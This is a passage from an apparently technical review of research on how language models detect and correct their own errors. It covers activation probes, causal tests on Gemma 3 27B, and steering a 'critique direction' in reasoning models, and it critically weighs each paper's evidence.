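Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) looked for a separate checking signal in a larger model, using recalled facts instead of sums. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, they had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions, judge each answer and then answer again. It got 75.5% right the first time and 79.2% the second. When judging, it accepted 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones, a balanced accuracy of 65%. It was better at rejecting wrong answers it had not produced, even plausible ones.

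The researchers probed Gemma's activations at the line break just after the answer, before it had read the request to judge that answer. Among wrong answers, the probe separated those Gemma would later reject from those it would accept with a separation score of 0.96, where guessing scores 0.5. The best combination of outward signs, such as stated confidence, scored 0.72. Gemma's verdict was therefore largely formed before it read the request.

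Kumaran and colleagues argue that this signal is partly independent of the one that produces answers. Their measurements support this. Among Gemma's wrong answers, the probability it had given an answer did not predict whether it would accept that answer (0.48), but its stated confidence did (0.74). Their theoretical argument is less convincing. They say that a model with only the signal that produces answers could never conclude that it was wrong, because that signal always favours the chosen answer. But the most probable answer can have a probability of only 30%, which would be a good reason to reject it.

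A causal test replaced the activations at the answer's tokens with averages during the judging step, which left Gemma almost unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone, in layer 30 of 62, recovered about 74% of the lost ability. Removing only those activations did not reduce the ability, apparently because the last token of the answer carried much the same information. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern.

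A probe could also predict the verdict from some later tokens, but restoring those tokens had no effect. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) describes a similar case in which probes could read the intermediate steps of a calculation, but the model did not reach its answer mainly through those steps.

These experiments extend the idea that solving and checking are partly separate to a model about seven times the size of the largest in *The Validation Gap*. They do not replicate that paper's experiments, because they involve no calculation and do not compare complete circuits for solving and judging.

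The verdict may depend on yet another part of the network. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) divides the circuit for rating texts into a core that evaluates them and a branch that depends on the format of the answer. A model with this division could detect an error and still give the wrong verdict.

### Do activations reveal whether an answer is right?

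Many researchers have used probes to predict directly whether an answer is correct. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), probes detected wrong calculations with 80 to 90% accuracy in the final layers, but did little better than guessing before about layer 15. This agrees with Bertolazzi and colleagues' finding that the result appears in the later layers. Probes trained on bare sums also worked on the steps of school mathematics problems.

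*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on solutions to 100 competition problems. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe separated right solutions from wrong ones with a score of 0.95 on 200 new problems. The model's stated confidence scored only 0.67, because its average confidence was 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones. After just the first step of reasoning, the probe scored 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that read the text of that step.

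The other models tested on new problems scored 0.72 to 0.85. The highest figure, 0.98 for a 72-billion-parameter model, comes from repeatedly splitting the same 100 problems into training and test sets, so it is weaker evidence about large models.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that models detect their own errors but hide them. However, a probe can do well just by recognising hard problems. Such a probe would give every attempt at the same problem the same score.

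Comparing right and wrong attempts at the same problem controls for difficulty. In several models the probe rated the wrong attempts worse, but the difference was small in Qwen2.5-14B and slightly reversed in a DeepSeek reasoning model. The probe was also little help in choosing among attempts. When Qwen2.5-3B made 12 attempts at each problem, the probe's choice was right 62% of the time, while the most common answer was right 75% of the time. At least one attempt was right on 88% of the problems. These results are what we would expect if the probe mostly measured difficulty.

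If a probe predicts success before there is an answer to check, it must be relying on the difficulty of the task. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe predicted whether a program would pass its tests before the model had written any of it, with a separation of 0.88, compared with 0.66 for prompt length alone. The model's activations evidently reflect how likely it is to succeed, rather than a judgement of an answer.

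*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested whether a probe that predicts success from a model's activations detects more than the question's difficulty. After 48 tokens of reasoning, and before any answer, the probe scored 0.76, compared with 0.52 for simple features of the text. A language model trained to read the visible text predicted success across questions about as well as the activations did. But some signal remained when the probe compared two answers to the same question, which difficulty cannot explain.

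Activations may also add little to what a careful observer can learn from the output. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) combined all the output information available when the model answers. Adding activations improved separation by only about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones.

Models that reason at length may encode whether an answer is correct but fail to use that information. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) found that probes could predict whether intermediate answers were correct, yet the models kept rechecking correct ones. Stopping the reasoning when the probe rated an answer as very likely correct saved many tokens. Some of the redundant rechecks that Long and colleagues counted may therefore occur because models use this information poorly.

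### A direction that makes models more critical

In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that controls error detection. They use "critique" to mean detecting and correcting errors, not describing them. They studied Qwen3-4B and three DeepSeek-R1 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, all of which reason at length before giving a final answer.

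GPT-5 wrote the opening of the reasoning, including a mistake, and the model continued from there. In one problem, a woman collects 16 eggs, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The opening added 3 and 4 to get 6. The 32-billion-parameter model continued to a total of $20, then gave the correct $18 as its final answer without mentioning the mistake.

On school mathematics problems, the DeepSeek models reached the right answer despite wrong reasoning in 55 to 78% of cases, and openly corrected the mistake in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B corrected the mistake openly in 43% of cases and silently, by giving the right answer despite wrong reasoning, in 20%. Phan and colleagues take the silent corrections as evidence of a hidden ability to detect errors.

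The models may have solved the problem again. In the egg problem, the model works out 3 + 4 = 7 afresh in its final answer, which doesn't require noticing the earlier mistake. The researchers tried to rule this out by hiding the question, and silent corrections remained common. But the faulty reasoning still contained the 3, the 4 and the 16, so the model could redo the sum from those. Silent corrections also occurred in no more than 1.9% of cases without planted errors.

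To extract the direction, the researchers used 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly both with and without a planted error. They averaged the activations over the final answer in each case and took the difference:

critique direction = average of (activations after planted error − activations after correct reasoning)

They then added this direction, multiplied by a number α between −1 and 1, to the activations of one middle layer. A positive α should make the model more critical, and a negative α should make it less critical. The words most closely associated with the direction included "Wait", "Nope" and "wrongly".

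A direction found this way could represent the presence of a planted error rather than the model's detection of it. Phan and colleagues tested this using cases in which the model had failed to recover from the error. Their original probe classified about two thirds of these failures as recoveries, compared with nearly all of the real recoveries, so it seems to respond to both the error's presence and its detection. A new probe trained only on cases with planted errors could still tell recoveries from failures.

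As expected, steering along the critique direction with α = 1 made models better at finding the first faulty step in a solution. Accuracy rose by 1.8 to 2.5 points on ProcessBench, a set of mathematics solutions, and by 1.3 to 7.3 points on BIG-Bench Mistake, which covers other kinds of reasoning. With α = −1, accuracy fell in every model on both tests. Steering with the model's representation of the word "wrong" had no consistent effect. The critique direction had a larger effect on how well models recovered from planted errors. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on school problems rose from 77% to nearly 90% when the researchers strengthened the direction, and fell to just over 50% when they weakened it.

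With these changes, the models judged solutions more accurately and didn't just object more often. On ProcessBench, a score that combines accuracy on faulty and on correct solutions rose by about two points in all four models, and a model has to locate an error to get credit for it.

### Small gains on ordinary problems

Without planted errors, steering changed much less. Each cell gives accuracy with the direction strengthened, unchanged and weakened:

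| Model | AIME24 | AIME25 | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 56.7 / 56.7 / 50.0 | 53.3 / 46.7 / 50.0 | 62.9 / 57.7 / 50.8 | 92.8 / 93.0 / 92.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 50.0 / 50.0 / 40.0 | 30.0 / 30.0 / 30.0 | 70.7 / 70.7 / 69.4 | 89.9 / 89.9 / 89.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 60.0 / 56.7 / 56.7 | 46.7 / 46.7 / 36.7 | 70.3 / 71.3 / 68.6 | 95.6 / 94.2 / 92.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 66.7 / 63.3 / 60.0 | 53.3 / 53.3 / 50.0 | 89.6 / 89.2 / 89.1 | 95.0 / 94.3 / 94.2 |

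Strengthening the direction raised accuracy in seven of the 16 comparisons, left it unchanged in seven and lowered it in two, although Phan and colleagues describe the gains as consistent. The average gain was 1.2 points. Weakening the direction lowered accuracy in 13 comparisons, and the average drop across all 16 was 2.8 points. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so in several comparisons the difference amounts to a single problem.

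The 5.2-point gain for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K is also doubtful. Without steering, the model solved 57.7% of the problems in this test but about 96% in another of the paper's tests. Something other than the difficulty of the mathematics, such as unfinished answers, may have lowered the first score, and steering may have partly fixed that problem.

The researchers suggest two reasons for the modest gains. The first is that they derived the direction from simple arithmetic slips, whereas a model often fails on AIME because it lacks the necessary knowledge. Some evidence supports this. A direction derived from harder problems raised the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy at finding errors in olympiad-level solutions by up to 5.2 points, compared with 3.0 for the original direction.

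The second reason is that they added the direction at every step, even when there was no error, which can lead a model to revise correct reasoning. Qwen3-4B did become somewhat worse at recognising correct solutions. The new direction's benefit for the largest model also shrank from 5.2 points at α = 0.4 to 1.7 at α = 1, as we would expect if stronger steering caused more over-revision. Steering only when a probe detects a likely error might avoid this, if the probe measured more than difficulty.

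Yuan and colleagues also tried steering the models by removing the direction that their probe associated with errors. This raised accuracy by at most four points, and strong steering lowered the smaller model's by six. They conclude that the signal can reveal errors but not correct them. On ordinary problems, both they and Phan and colleagues found only small gains, although their conclusions sound opposed. The direction that best separates two groups may not be the one the model uses, so a failure to steer with a probe's direction is weak evidence that no useful direction exists.

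The critique direction is probably more than a tendency to reflect. Weakening it usually lowered accuracy, whereas *ReflCtrl* (2025) reports that suppressing a reflection direction reduced reasoning by up to 43.2% without lowering accuracy. *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models* (2025) found that suppressing reflection is easier than inducing it. Similarly, weakening the critique direction had a larger effect than strengthening it.

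But better answers after steering do not prove that a direction represents correctness, because directions for behaviours such as reflection can raise accuracy indirectly (*On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, 2026). *Reflection Steering* (2026) notes that a direction extracted by comparing reflective with other reasoning also contains some general reasoning, which researchers can only partly remove. If the same is true of the critique direction, strengthening it could improve both checking and solving without either ability helping the other.
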